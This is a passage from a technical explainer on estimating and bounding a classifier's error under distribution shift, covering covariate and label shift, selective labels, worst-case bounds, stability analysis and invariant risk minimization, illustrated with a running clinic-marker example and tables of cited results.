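- h(x) · P(x|y) is a proper probability distribution for every outcome.
- No outcome's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.
- Every outcome still occurs under Q.

The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 for every outcome restricts h a lot. Take a test with high, medium and low readings, which occur in 60%, 30% and 10% of the ill and in 10%, 30% and 60% of the healthy. High and low readings could both become 20% more common in both groups if medium ones became about 47% rarer. But high readings could not become more common while low ones became rarer, because no h would make both sets of probabilities add up to 1. For a marker with only two values, the requirement forces h to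 be 1 everywhere, so at the clinic general conditional shift is the same as label shift and gives 14%.

Lang and Liu use their result to build a classifier without estimating h. For a patient with a given x, h(x) multiplies the probability of every outcome equally, so it cancels out. The same cancellation lets an evaluator estimate risk by averaging the expected loss over the new inputs.

### When only some outcomes are on record

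So far, every patient at the first clinic has had a known outcome. In practice, doctors order tests for some patients and not others, and banks learn about repayment only from people who got a loan. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call this the selective labels problem and combine it with covariate shift. They make four assumptions:

- Among old patients with the same x, whether the outcome is on record has nothing to do with what the outcome is.
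- P(y|x) is the same in deployment.
- Every kind of old patient has some minimum chance of a recorded outcome.
- The importance weight has an upper limit.

Write π(x) for the chance that an old patient with input x has a recorded outcome, and let D be 1 if the outcome is on record and 0 if it isn't. Then

R_Q = E_P[w(x) · (D/π(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y)].

Suppose the first clinic confirmed the diagnosis of all 200 marker-positive patients but only a random half of the 800 marker-negative ones. The records contain 40 false alarms and 20 missed cases among 600 patients, an error rate of 10% instead of the true 8%. Applying only the covariate-shift weights to these 600 gives 15%. Also counting each recorded marker-negative patient twice, because π is one half, brings the estimate back to 12.5%.

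Under the four assumptions, w(x)/π(x) is proportional to how common an input is in deployment divided by how common it is among the old patients with recorded outcomes. An evaluator could therefore treat those patients alone as P and use ordinary covariate-shift weights. It would be a mistake to compute the weights from all the old patients and then apply them only to the ones with outcomes.

Ulichney and Coston's estimator guards against errors in the weights. It first predicts the model's loss for each new input and averages the predictions. It then adds a correction, the weighted average gap between actual and predicted losses among the labelled old patients. If an evaluator at the clinic wrongly predicted a 10% error rate for everybody, the first step would give 10% and the correction would add the missing 2.5 points. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the predicted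 losses and in the weights, so it is small when both are reasonably accurate. The method, known as double machine learning, uses one set of data to fit the loss predictions and the weights, and another to compute the final estimate.

They tested it on the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained a model at a hospital with typical demographics and estimated its risk at three others: one with younger patients and more African American patients, one with more white patients, and one with older patients. They used real patient characteristics but simulated the outcomes, then hid more and more of the older patients' outcomes while keeping the total number of labels about the same.

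The proposed estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the risk everywhere, and its bias grew as labels for older patients became scarcer. A method that corrected only for missing labels did well when the hospital had not changed but was biased at the other three. The proposed estimator's advantage was smaller on total error, which also includes random scatter. One of the simpler methods did about as well at each of two hospitals, and the results for the third were too noisy to rank the methods.

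The researchers generated outcomes by the same rule at every hospital, so the experiment tests the estimator but doesn't test the assumption that P(y|x) stays the same. In separate simulations, every method became more biased as P(y|x) changed more. The researchers also applied the methods to real laboratory results, such as signs of heart trouble, and the methods sometimes gave clearly different estimates. Nobody knows the outcomes of patients who never had the test, so those results can't show which estimate was right.

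### What can be tested without new outcomes

A change in the inputs is easy to test for. The University of Pennsylvania lecture reuses the classifier that separates P from Q. If the two input distributions are the same, the classifier should be right on about half of a fresh, evenly mixed sample. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, an evaluator with 200 such inputs would require at least 113 correct guesses. At the clinics, guessing "second clinic" for every marker-positive patient would get about 130 right. The lecture calls this covariate shift detection, but the name is too narrow, because label shift would also change the inputs and produce the same result.

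Overlap can be partly tested. Very large weights, or regions where the classifier is almost certain that an input came from Q, suggest poor overlap. But a finite sample can't show that every possible deployment case has a counterpart under P, and rare cases are the easiest to miss.

Label shift can sometimes be refuted too. It requires the distribution of new inputs to be a mixture of the old input distributions for each outcome. Since the marker is positive in 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, any mixture of the two groups must have a marker rate between 5% and 80%, so a rate of 90% in the new data would refute label shift. A rate of 50% is consistent with label shift, but it could also occur if label shift were false.

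No such test exists for covariate shift. Any new input distribution that overlaps with the old one forms a valid Q when combined with the old P(y|x), so the new inputs alone can never disprove the assumption. Ulichney and Coston likewise list stable P(y|x) among the assumptions that observable data cannot directly test. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that a change in P(y|x) is ill-defined where the inputs of the two settings don't overlap.

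### How often P(y|x) changes in tabular data

Once outcomes from Q exist, researchers can measure how much of a performance drop comes from each source. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the basic split. Let L_P(x) be the model's expected loss at input x under P, and L_Q(x) its expected loss there under Q. Then

R_Q − R_P = (E_Q[L_P(x)] − E_P[L_P(x)]) + E_Q[L_Q(x) − L_P(x)].

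The bracketed difference is the effect of new inputs, and the last term is the effect of a changed P(y|x). If label shift held at the second clinic, the error rate would rise by 6 percentage points, 4.5 from the new inputs and 1.5 from the changed relationship between marker results and labels.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured this on US census and traffic data. They used a related method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares outcomes only on inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. Among 169 pairs of settings where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed P(y|x) accounted for over half the drop in 87.2% (the paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%). Individual cases varied a lot:

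| Data | Trained on → used on | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause changes in P(y|x). Suppose that 90% of marker-positive smokers and 70% of marker-positive non-smokers are ill, and that the first clinic has equal numbers of each but doesn't record smoking. Then 80% of its marker-positive patients are ill. If 80% of the second clinic's marker-positive patients smoke, the illness rate among its marker-positive patients is 86%, even though the rates for smokers and non-smokers are the same as at the first clinic. If both clinics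 recorded smoking, the covariate shift assumption would hold again. Images and text usually contain most of what a person needs to decide the label, so Liu and colleagues expect strong changes in P(y|x) to be less common there.

The 87.2% covers only pairs with large drops in accuracy, and most of the shifts were moves from one place to another, so it is not the chance that P(y|x) will change in a new deployment. On popular benchmarks that train on one demographic group and test on another, such as white men and non-white women, the model trained on the larger group did almost as well on the smaller group as the best model available. That suggests P(y|x) was much the same in both groups.

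Later work mostly extends the same line of research. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers 8 datasets and 172 pairs and still finds that changes in P(y|x) are the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts between places, but draws them from three of the same census datasets. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* provides more independent evidence. It covers 15 tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare, and finds that performance gaps are strongly related to changes in how common each outcome is. These changes alone don't establish label shift, which also requires a stable P(x|y), but they are a reason to run the label-shift calculation alongside the covariate-shift one.

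## Assuming that the shift is bounded

Covariate shift and label shift both require some part of the distribution to stay exactly the same. A looser assumption lets every part change, but only by a limited amount. The evaluator chooses a measure of the distance between distributions and assumes that Q lies within some distance of P, called the radius. This gives a worst-case bound on R_Q instead of an estimate. The model's risk is no higher than the bound under any distribution within the radius.

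### Total variation and density ratios

The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is also the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. For a loss between 0 and 1,

R_Q − R_P = Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The sum is largest when the loss is 1 for every case that became more common and 0 for every case that became rarer. It then equals the probability that moved, TV(P, Q), so R_Q is at most R_P + TV(P, Q).

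The other common measure is the density ratio. Suppose no case, meaning no combination of input and outcome, is more than k times as likely under Q as under P. Then

R_Q = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ Σ k · P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) = k · R_P.

This bound holds for any nonnegative loss, even an unbounded one, but it requires overlap. If 1% of deployment patients are of a kind that never occurs under P, no finite k is large enough, even though the total variation distance could be as small as 0.01.

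### The bounds at the second clinic

If covariate shift holds at the second clinic, ill marker-positive patients go from 16% of the total to 40%, and healthy marker-positive patients from 4% to 10%. That moves 30% of the probability, so the distance is 0.3 and the bound is 8% + 30% = 38%. If label shift holds, ill marker-positive patients go from 16% of the total to 48%, and ill marker-negative patients from 4% to 12%. The distance is then 0.4 and the bound is 48%. An evaluator who sets the radius at 0.3 has therefore excluded label shift, perhaps without noticing.

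Density ratios give lower figures. The largest ratio is 2.5 under covariate shift and 3 under label shift, so a limit of 3 covers both shifts and gives a bound of 3 × 8% = 24%.

An evaluator can also use the known marker rate and assume a limit only on the change in outcomes. The model was wrong about 20% of marker-positive patients and 5% of marker-negative ones. If each of these error rates at most doubles, R_Q is at most 0.5 · 40% + 0.5 · 10% = 25%.

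| Assumption | Upper bound on R_Q | Allows covariate shift (12.5%)? | Allows label shift (14%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.3 | 38% | Yes | No |
| Total variation at most 0.4 | 48% | Yes | Yes |
| Density ratio at most 2.5 | 20% | Yes | No |
| Density ratio at most 3 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Error in each marker group at most doubles | 25% | Yes | No |

In the "No" rows, the bound still exceeds 14%, but only by luck. Under label shift, for example, the error among marker-negative patients rises from 5% to 24%.

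The total variation bound is loose because it allows all the moved probability to land on the model's mistakes. An error rate of 38% would require healthy marker-positive patients to rise from 4% of all patients to 34%. The gap widens when a missed case has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The evaluator must then multiply the distance by the largest loss, so a radius of 0.4 gives 0.44 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.44 per patient. A ratio limit of 3 gives 3 × 0.44 = 1.32, not far above the 1.22 that label shift would produce.

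Sampling error affects the ratio bound more than the total variation bound. The 95% interval for R_P extended to about 9.7%. Using that upper limit raises the total variation bound by 1.7 points and the ratio bound by three times as much, to 29%.

A bound on the shift usually gives a lower limit on R_Q as well as an upper one. With a marker rate of 50% and a ratio limit of 3, R_Q must lie between 2% and 24%. This is called partial identification, which means that the data and the assumptions fix a range for a quantity but not a single value.

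### Worst-case subpopulations

Distributionally robust optimization methods train a model to do well on the worst distribution within a radius. Evaluators can apply the same idea to an existing model. With a density-ratio limit of k, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the 1/k of cases with the highest loss. For k = 3, that is the worst third of the first clinic's patients, about 333 people, including all 80 whom the model got wrong. The model's error rate on this group is 24%, the same as the bound.

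This is very pessimistic, because no real clinic selects its patients by whether a model will be wrong about them. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the selection depend only on variables that the evaluator chooses. If it can depend only on the marker, the worst 40% of patients consists of all 200 marker-positive patients and 200 marker-negative ones. The model is wrong about 50 of these 400, or 12.5%, the same as the earlier covariate-shift estimate.

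Their method also lets the evaluator hold some variables fixed. The evaluator sorts the variables into three groups: Z, whose distribution must not change; W, whose distribution given Z may change; and V, everything else. Then

P = P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z),

and only the middle factor shifts. For example, doctors at a new hospital might order a laboratory test more often for the same kinds of patients. Here W is the test order, while Z holds demographics and disease status. Letting all the inputs shift instead would mix a change in testing habits with a change in patients' ages. When they let all of a real diagnostic model's features shift, the worst-case age distribution came out very different from the observed one.

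To estimate the worst case, the method predicts the model's loss for each combination of W and Z, finds the cutoff that separates the worst share from the rest, and averages the losses above it. A correction similar to Ulichney and Coston's limits how much errors in those predictions affect the estimate. The estimate gets noisier as the share gets smaller.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a sepsis model trained at one hospital, using 10,000 held-out emergency patients. Doctors there ordered a certain test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%. The two hospitals had similar patients and sepsis rates. In the first hospital's data, the ordering rate reached 23% in the worst 39% of cases, so they used that share to predict the model's worst-case accuracy. Its actual accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to the prediction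 and well inside the prediction's 95% confidence interval.

That is encouraging, though it is only one model and one pair of similar hospitals. The researchers also estimated the size of the shift from the second hospital's ordering rate, which an evaluator can do only if the variable that shifts can be observed before release. They found that accuracy fell most where doctors tested widely instead of selectively, which is useful for hospitals to know and could go on a warning label. They note that the method can change how often events occur but cannot evaluate situations missing from the data, so emergency-department records won't show how a model performs in intensive care.

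### The Ben-David bound

With many features, even the distance between the two input distributions is hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of total variation for arbitrary distributions. It also counts differences that no classifier under consideration would ever respond to. They therefore use the distance from the impossibility theorems, based on disagreements between classifiers in a class H. For any f in H,

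R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ · d_H(P, Q) + λ, where λ is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) for any h in H.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ, the best joint predictor.

- Under Q, the model f can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. So R_Q(f) is at most their disagreement under Q plus R_Q(h*).
- Their disagreement under Q exceeds their disagreement under P by at most half the distance.
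- Under P, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound. We can estimate its first term from labelled samples from P, and its second from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. The third contains R_Q(h*), which depends on outcomes nobody has seen.

At the clinic, H has four members: follow the marker, do the opposite, call everyone ill, or call everyone healthy. The largest change in any disagreement region is the 30-point rise in marker-positive patients, so the middle term is 30%. The data are the same in the following three cases, but λ differs. Under covariate shift, λ is 8% + 12.5% = 20.5% and the bound is 58.5%. Under label shift, λ is 22% and the bound is 60%. If the old outcomes were reversed, λ would be 77.5% and the bound would be 115.5%, which is too high to limit the error at all.

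The bound is also circular in the first two cases, where the best joint predictor is the clinic's own model and λ therefore includes R_Q, the number the evaluator wants. It helps only if someone has an independent reason to think λ is small, such as knowing that trained people label both kinds of cases easily and in the same way.

In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) tightens the bound but keeps λ. The first two terms are replaced by the largest value, over all h in H, of the model's disagreement with h under Q minus h's error under P. At the clinic, calling everyone healthy gives the largest value, 50% − 20% = 30%, and the bound under covariate shift falls from 58.5% to 50.5%. Stavropoulos also warns against reweighting the training data to bring the two input distributions closer, because this can increase λ by any amount without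 anyone noticing.

The middle term is also a problem for neural networks, because a class as rich as theirs can separate almost any two samples. Redko and colleagues show two samples that a linear classifier cannot separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the same two samples can be close or far apart depending on H.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 published bounds of this kind. Twenty-two contained a term that nobody can estimate without deployment labels, and none of the papers had computed its whole bound on data. They then computed four bounds, including adapted versions, on digit images and chest X-rays, with shifts built so that covariate shift and overlap held. All four exceeded 100%. Using part of the training data to set a better starting point for the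 analysis brought some of them down to useful values. The tightest bound that needed no deployment labels used importance weighting, which relies on covariate shift.

Much of the looseness arose because the analysis had to allow for a network fitted to the same data. An evaluator with a fixed model and a held-out test set doesn't need to make that allowance.

### Replacing λ with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement-discrepancy bound has the same general form as the Ben-David bound but drops λ. It instead assumes that the model's error rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic does, where the critic is a second classifier trained to disagree with the model under Q.

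The critic condition is weaker than a total variation limit of 0.3, although both give 38% at the clinic. Label shift exceeds the total variation limit but easily satisfies the critic condition, because the error rises by only 6 points.

The bound is also tighter than Ben-David's because the critic only has to disagree with one given model, while Ben-David's distance is defined over every pair of classifiers in H, most of which nobody intends to use.

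In practice the critic is a linear classifier on the network's internal features or output scores. The full bound adds a term for sampling error. With 1,000 patients from each clinic and a 1% chance that the bound fails, this term is almost 11 percentage points, which would raise the clinic's bound to about 49%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks and compared it with methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs, including Garg and colleagues' earlier method. The table gives the share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than predicted, and the average gap between predicted and true error.

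| Method | Error no higher than predicted | Same, after domain-adversarial training | Average gap, ordinary training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' estimator | 29% | 13% | 6.7 |
| Critic using output scores | 99% | 75% | 14.9 |
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 |

An unbiased estimator should be too high about as often as too low. The earlier estimator was too optimistic on 71% of shifts, so the critic's wider margin matters for a release decision.

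Domain-adversarial training, in the middle column, penalises a network for learning features that reveal which distribution an input came from. That makes it hard for a critic to agree with the model under P and disagree with it under Q, even when the true outcomes have changed a lot. Rosenfeld and Garg used the true labels afterwards to confirm, with high probability, that the condition had held on more than half of the datasets. These datasets are all image tasks, and the condition may fail more often on tabular data, where P(y|x) often changes.

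### Algorithms that may refuse

An algorithm could also give a guarantee only when the new inputs look safe. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled samples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either refuses or accepts and returns a classifier. In the simplest version, one rule from a known class labels every case under both P and Q without error, and the learner must meet two requirements with high probability:

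- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error under Q is at most a chosen ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always refusing.

One of their algorithms compares moments, meaning the averages of the features, their squares, their products and so on up to some degree. It returns no rule if these differ noticeably between P and Q. If the moments match, any low-degree polynomial has almost the same average under both distributions. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so a polynomial that fits the correct rule well under P must also fit it well under Q. This works for any class of rules that low-degree polynomials can closely approximate from above and below.

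Another algorithm learns halfspaces, rules that assign a different class to each side of a flat boundary. It uses the training data to locate the boundary precisely. Only inputs close to the boundary remain in doubt, so it checks that few new inputs fall there.

Neither test uses outcomes from Q. If every outcome at a new clinic were reversed, the inputs would still pass, and the learner would certify a classifier that was almost always wrong. The definition excludes this case by assuming that the same rule applies in both places. When no rule is perfect, the guarantee weakens to a multiple of λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Later versions of the definition specify λ plus the lowest error achievable under P. If the best rule errs on 8% of cases and nothing shifts, λ is 16%, and the classifier is guaranteed only an error of at most 24%.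 Stavropoulos's stricter definition is meant to remove this weakness.

Computing the certificate can also be slow. For d features, the running time of the general algorithm for halfspaces with imperfect labels grows roughly as d to the power 1/ε², which is impractical for small ε. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a much faster, polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, if the training inputs are well behaved.

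Some such condition on the training inputs is necessary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with no assumptions about P, refusing a whole set of inputs is computationally as hard as refusing individual cases. Known hardness results for refusing individual cases therefore also apply to refusing whole sets, even for halfspaces. The equivalence also means that an efficient algorithm for refusing whole sets yields one that refuses individual cases. A clinic would probably prefer to refuse individual cases, since it could send the unusual patients to a doctor and use the model for the rest.

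Completeness rules out refusal only when nothing has changed. At the second clinic, where the marker rate has more than doubled, a learner could refuse and still meet the definition. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds a tolerance, which someone has to choose. The learner filters out suspicious inputs and refuses only if their share exceeds a limit that grows with the tolerance.

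### Choosing the radius

The main criticism of all bounded-shift methods is that P doesn't determine how large the radius should be. Inputs from Q give only a lower bound. The marker rate at the second clinic rose by 30 points, so the total variation distance is at least 0.3 and the density ratio at least 2.5, but the outcomes could also have changed by any amount. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call choosing a plausible magnitude one of the biggest challenges in using worst-case measures.

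One way to set the radius is to calibrate it on past shifts. Suppose the model has already moved to 20 other clinics, and at 19 of them the error within each marker group rose by a factor of 1.5 or less. Using 1.5 instead of 2 lowers the bound at the second clinic from 25% to 18.75%. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) similarly sets the radius near a high quantile of forecast errors. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adjusts its radius using only past months and describes the result as an empirical tuning rule. That description is right, because a calibrated radius depends on the assumption that the next shift will resemble earlier ones.

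If past experience shows the size of a shift but not its direction, a worst-case bound is a natural choice. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that distributionally robust optimization then has an advantage over a rival method, because its radius can be set directly to the known size. But the bound may be wider than necessary. *Beyond Reweighting* compared methods on studies repeated at several sites. Intervals calculated by assuming no shift missed the true result too often. Worst-case intervals with a calibrated radius contained it often enough but were too wide. Using the observed shift in the inputs to predict the unseen shift in outcomes gave narrower intervals that still contained the true result often enough.

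The other reply is to report how large a shift would make the claim fail. Namkoong and colleagues ask the user for a tolerable loss and compute the smallest shift that would raise the loss above that level, which they call the stability of the system. They measure shifts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of Q/P.

Suppose the clinic will accept an error rate of up to 20%. The smallest shift that raises the error to 20% makes every kind of mistake 2.5 times as common and has a divergence of about 0.07. The change in the marker rate alone has a divergence of 0.22, so the shift at the second clinic is large enough to push the error past 20% if it went in the worst direction. It may not have, and under either covariate shift or label shift the error would stay well below 20%.

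This reply has a precedent in the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Researchers asked how strong an unrecorded cause, such as a hormone, would have to be to explain away the link, and found that it would have to be unrealistically strong. *The s-value* (2021) applies the same reasoning to statistical findings and can restrict the shift to chosen variables. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends it to corrupted data as well as changes in the mix of cases.

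Stability is useful for comparing models because the model that needs a larger shift to fail is usually the safer choice. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, two models of healthcare use had almost the same accuracy on 2015 data but very different accuracy in later years. In their experiments, the designs that scored as most stable performed well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

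For a single model, someone still has to judge whether the critical shift is plausible, and few people can tell how large a divergence of 0.07 is. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls stability measures more intuitive than worst-case risk because they don't require a radius in advance, but this is true only if their results are in units people understand. At the second clinic, an evaluator could say that the error stays at or below 20% unless the error rates within the marker groups rise by more than a factor of 1.6. A doctor who knows the marker could then judge whether such a rise is plausible.

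## Assuming that what held across past environments will hold in the next

An evaluator who calibrates a radius on earlier clinics is already relying on past environments. Labelled data from several environments can support more specific claims. The evaluator can check which relations between inputs and outcomes stayed the same across those environments, then assume that these relations will also hold in the new one.

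Suppose a hospital has also used the marker model and recorded every patient's diagnosis. At this hospital, 35% of patients are marker-positive, compared with 20% at the first clinic and 50% at the second. The covariate shift and label shift assumptions predict different diagnoses there.

| At the hospital | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients who are ill | 31.25% | 40% |
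| Marker-positive patients who are ill | 80% | 91.4% |
| False alarms, as a share of all patients | 7% | 3% |
| Missed cases, as a share of all patients | 3.25% | 8% |
| Error rate | 10.25% | 11% |

The overall error rate is a poor way to choose between covariate shift and label shift, because an evaluator would need about 6,500 patients before the gap of 0.75 points equalled two standard errors. The marker-positive patients are much more informative. Of 350 such patients, about 280 would be ill under covariate shift and about 320 under label shift, with a standard error of less than 8 patients. If the hospital finds 320, the evaluator has good reason to expect an error rate of 14% rather than 12.5% at the second clinic.

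That supports label shift at the second clinic but doesn't prove it. The hospital may have more marker-positive patients because the disease is more common nearby, while the second clinic has more because local doctors now refer people who test positive. Label shift would then hold at the hospital and covariate shift at the clinic, and the hospital's records can't rule this out.

More past environments help only if the next one resembles them in some way. One version of this assumption is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the sites' error rates is equally likely. The new site then has the highest error rate with probability 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of earlier sites. That is 1 in 3 with two earlier sites and 1 in 20 with 19. A marker rate of 50%, well above both earlier rates, is a reason to doubt exchangeability here.

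### Searching for a stable set of inputs

With only one marker, there is little to search through. If the records contain many inputs, some of them may have a stable relation to the outcome while others don't. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a method for finding the stable ones, known as invariant causal prediction. It assumes that for some set of inputs S*,

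P_e(y | x_S*) is the same in every environment e.

In the linear version, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs in S* plus noise. The weights and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of those inputs. The inputs can change in any way between environments. The direct causes of the outcome form such a set, as long as no environment changes how the outcome comes about.

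The search has three steps:

1. For each possible set of inputs S, fit one regression to the data from all environments together.
2. Reject S if the mean or variance of the prediction errors differs significantly between environments.
3. Report the inputs that appear in every set that survives.

Peters and colleagues prove that, with a valid test at level α, the reported inputs all belong to S* with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because S* is one of the sets tested, and the test rejects it with probability at most α. If S* survives, it contains every reported input, since a reported input must appear in every surviving set.

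With a single environment, the method has nothing to compare, so it cannot reject even the empty set and reports no inputs. It also reports none if the environments are too similar. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs give more than a million sets.

In the earlier smoking example, the share of marker-positive patients who are ill differs between sites only because the share who smoke differs too. With enough data, the method would reject the marker alone but keep the marker and smoking together.

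An evaluator can use a surviving set S to estimate risk if the model uses only the inputs in S and their relation to the outcome also holds under Q. The covariate-shift formula then gives R_Q with weights Q(x_S)/P(x_S). This doesn't work for a model that also uses other inputs. The evaluator also needs a complete surviving set, not just the inputs that the method reports. If the surviving sets are {age, marker} and {age, smoking}, the method reports only age, the input they share, and its relation to the outcome may be unstable on its own.

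The guarantee limits the chance of false claims about causes, but not the chance that an unstable set passes the test. In one gene-knockout example, the activity of one gene varied more after interventions than without them. Once Peters and colleagues took a second gene's activity into account, the difference was no longer significant, though a larger experiment might still have found a significant difference.

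The method also tests only whether P(y|x) is stable, not whether P(x|y) is. If label shift holds at the hospital, the share of marker-positive patients who are ill rises from 80% to 91.4%. The method would then reject both the marker and the empty set, even though P(x|y) has not changed. An evaluator should therefore test for label shift separately.

### Invariant risk minimization

Choosing a set of inputs makes little sense for photographs, because no group of pixels causes the label "cow". In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier for cows and camels that has learned to recognise pasture and desert, and so fails on cows at a beach. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country are in pastures, compared with 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable clue. The common practice of mixing the photographs together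 destroys this information.

Their method learns a representation, a function Φ that turns the raw input into features, and a predictor w that uses those features. The objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R_e(v∘Φ) over all predictors v, for every training environment e.

The first part is to keep risk low. The constraint is that no other predictor using the same features would have lower risk in any environment. For squared error, this means that the average outcome for given feature values is the same in every environment where those values occur.

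Solving one optimisation problem inside another is hard, so they propose a practical version, IRMv1. Here Φ(x) is the prediction itself, and w is a dummy number that multiplies it:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ.

If scaling all the predictions up or down would lower an environment's risk, the slope is not zero and the model is penalized. The number λ sets how much stability matters compared with low risk.

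An example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, illustrates the idea. The outcome y is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is y plus noise with a variance of 1. x₁ and the noise in y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

| Inputs used | Best weights, first environment | Best weights, second environment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| x₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
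| x₁ and x₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only x₁ has the same best weight in both environments. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the data, would rely mostly on x₂ because x₂ predicts with far smaller errors. The model's predictions would then be extremely inaccurate in a new environment where something else sets x₂ to a million.

An invariant predictor can have different risks in different environments. The stable rule is the best rule based on x₁ in both environments, but its error doubles between them. In the clinic model, if covariate shift holds everywhere, a marker result means the same at all three sites, but the error rate is 8% at the first clinic, 10.25% at the hospital and 12.5% at the second clinic. Evaluators can use invariance to identify which relation to carry over, but to calculate the risk they also need to know how common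 each kind of case is and, for squared error, how much noise there is.

Whether the constraint detects a change in P(y|x) also depends on the loss. Under label shift, the chance that a marker-positive patient is ill rises from 80% to 91.4% to 96% across the sites, but predicting illness is the best choice at all of them. The marker rule would therefore satisfy the constraint under 0-1 loss even though P(y|x) had changed. Squared error would reveal the change because the best predicted probability differs between sites.

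### Why invariant risk minimization can fail

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied the method with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental features, have a relation to the label that changes between environments. When the input is a linear function of these features, the method finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. If the number of training environments is equal or smaller, the method relies on environmental features.

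Suppose the environmental features are the greenness and brightness of the background, scaled so that the averages for camels are the negatives of those for cows. Cows average 2 on greenness and 1 on brightness in one country, and 1 and 2 in another, so the sum of the two features averages 3 in both. If the spread of the sum is also the same, a predictor can use it without violating the constraint. In a country where the sum averages −3 for cows, the same predictor would mistake most cows for camels. A third training country would usually expose the problem, but with three environmental features, another combination would have the same average in all three countries. Photographs probably have far more environmental features than there are environments to train on.

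With the same number of environments or fewer, some predictors based only on environmental features have lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. For nonlinear inputs, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that nearly satisfies the practical objective and nearly matches the best invariant predictor in training, but behaves like an ordinary model in any environment that is different enough. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this predictor, but an evaluator with data only from the training environments could hardly tell it apart from a good one.

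*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that invariant risk minimization can fail with just two binary inputs. The first input differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in a new one. The table gives each predictor's loss, which is half the squared error.

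| Environment | Ordinary training | Exact method | Practical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| New environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

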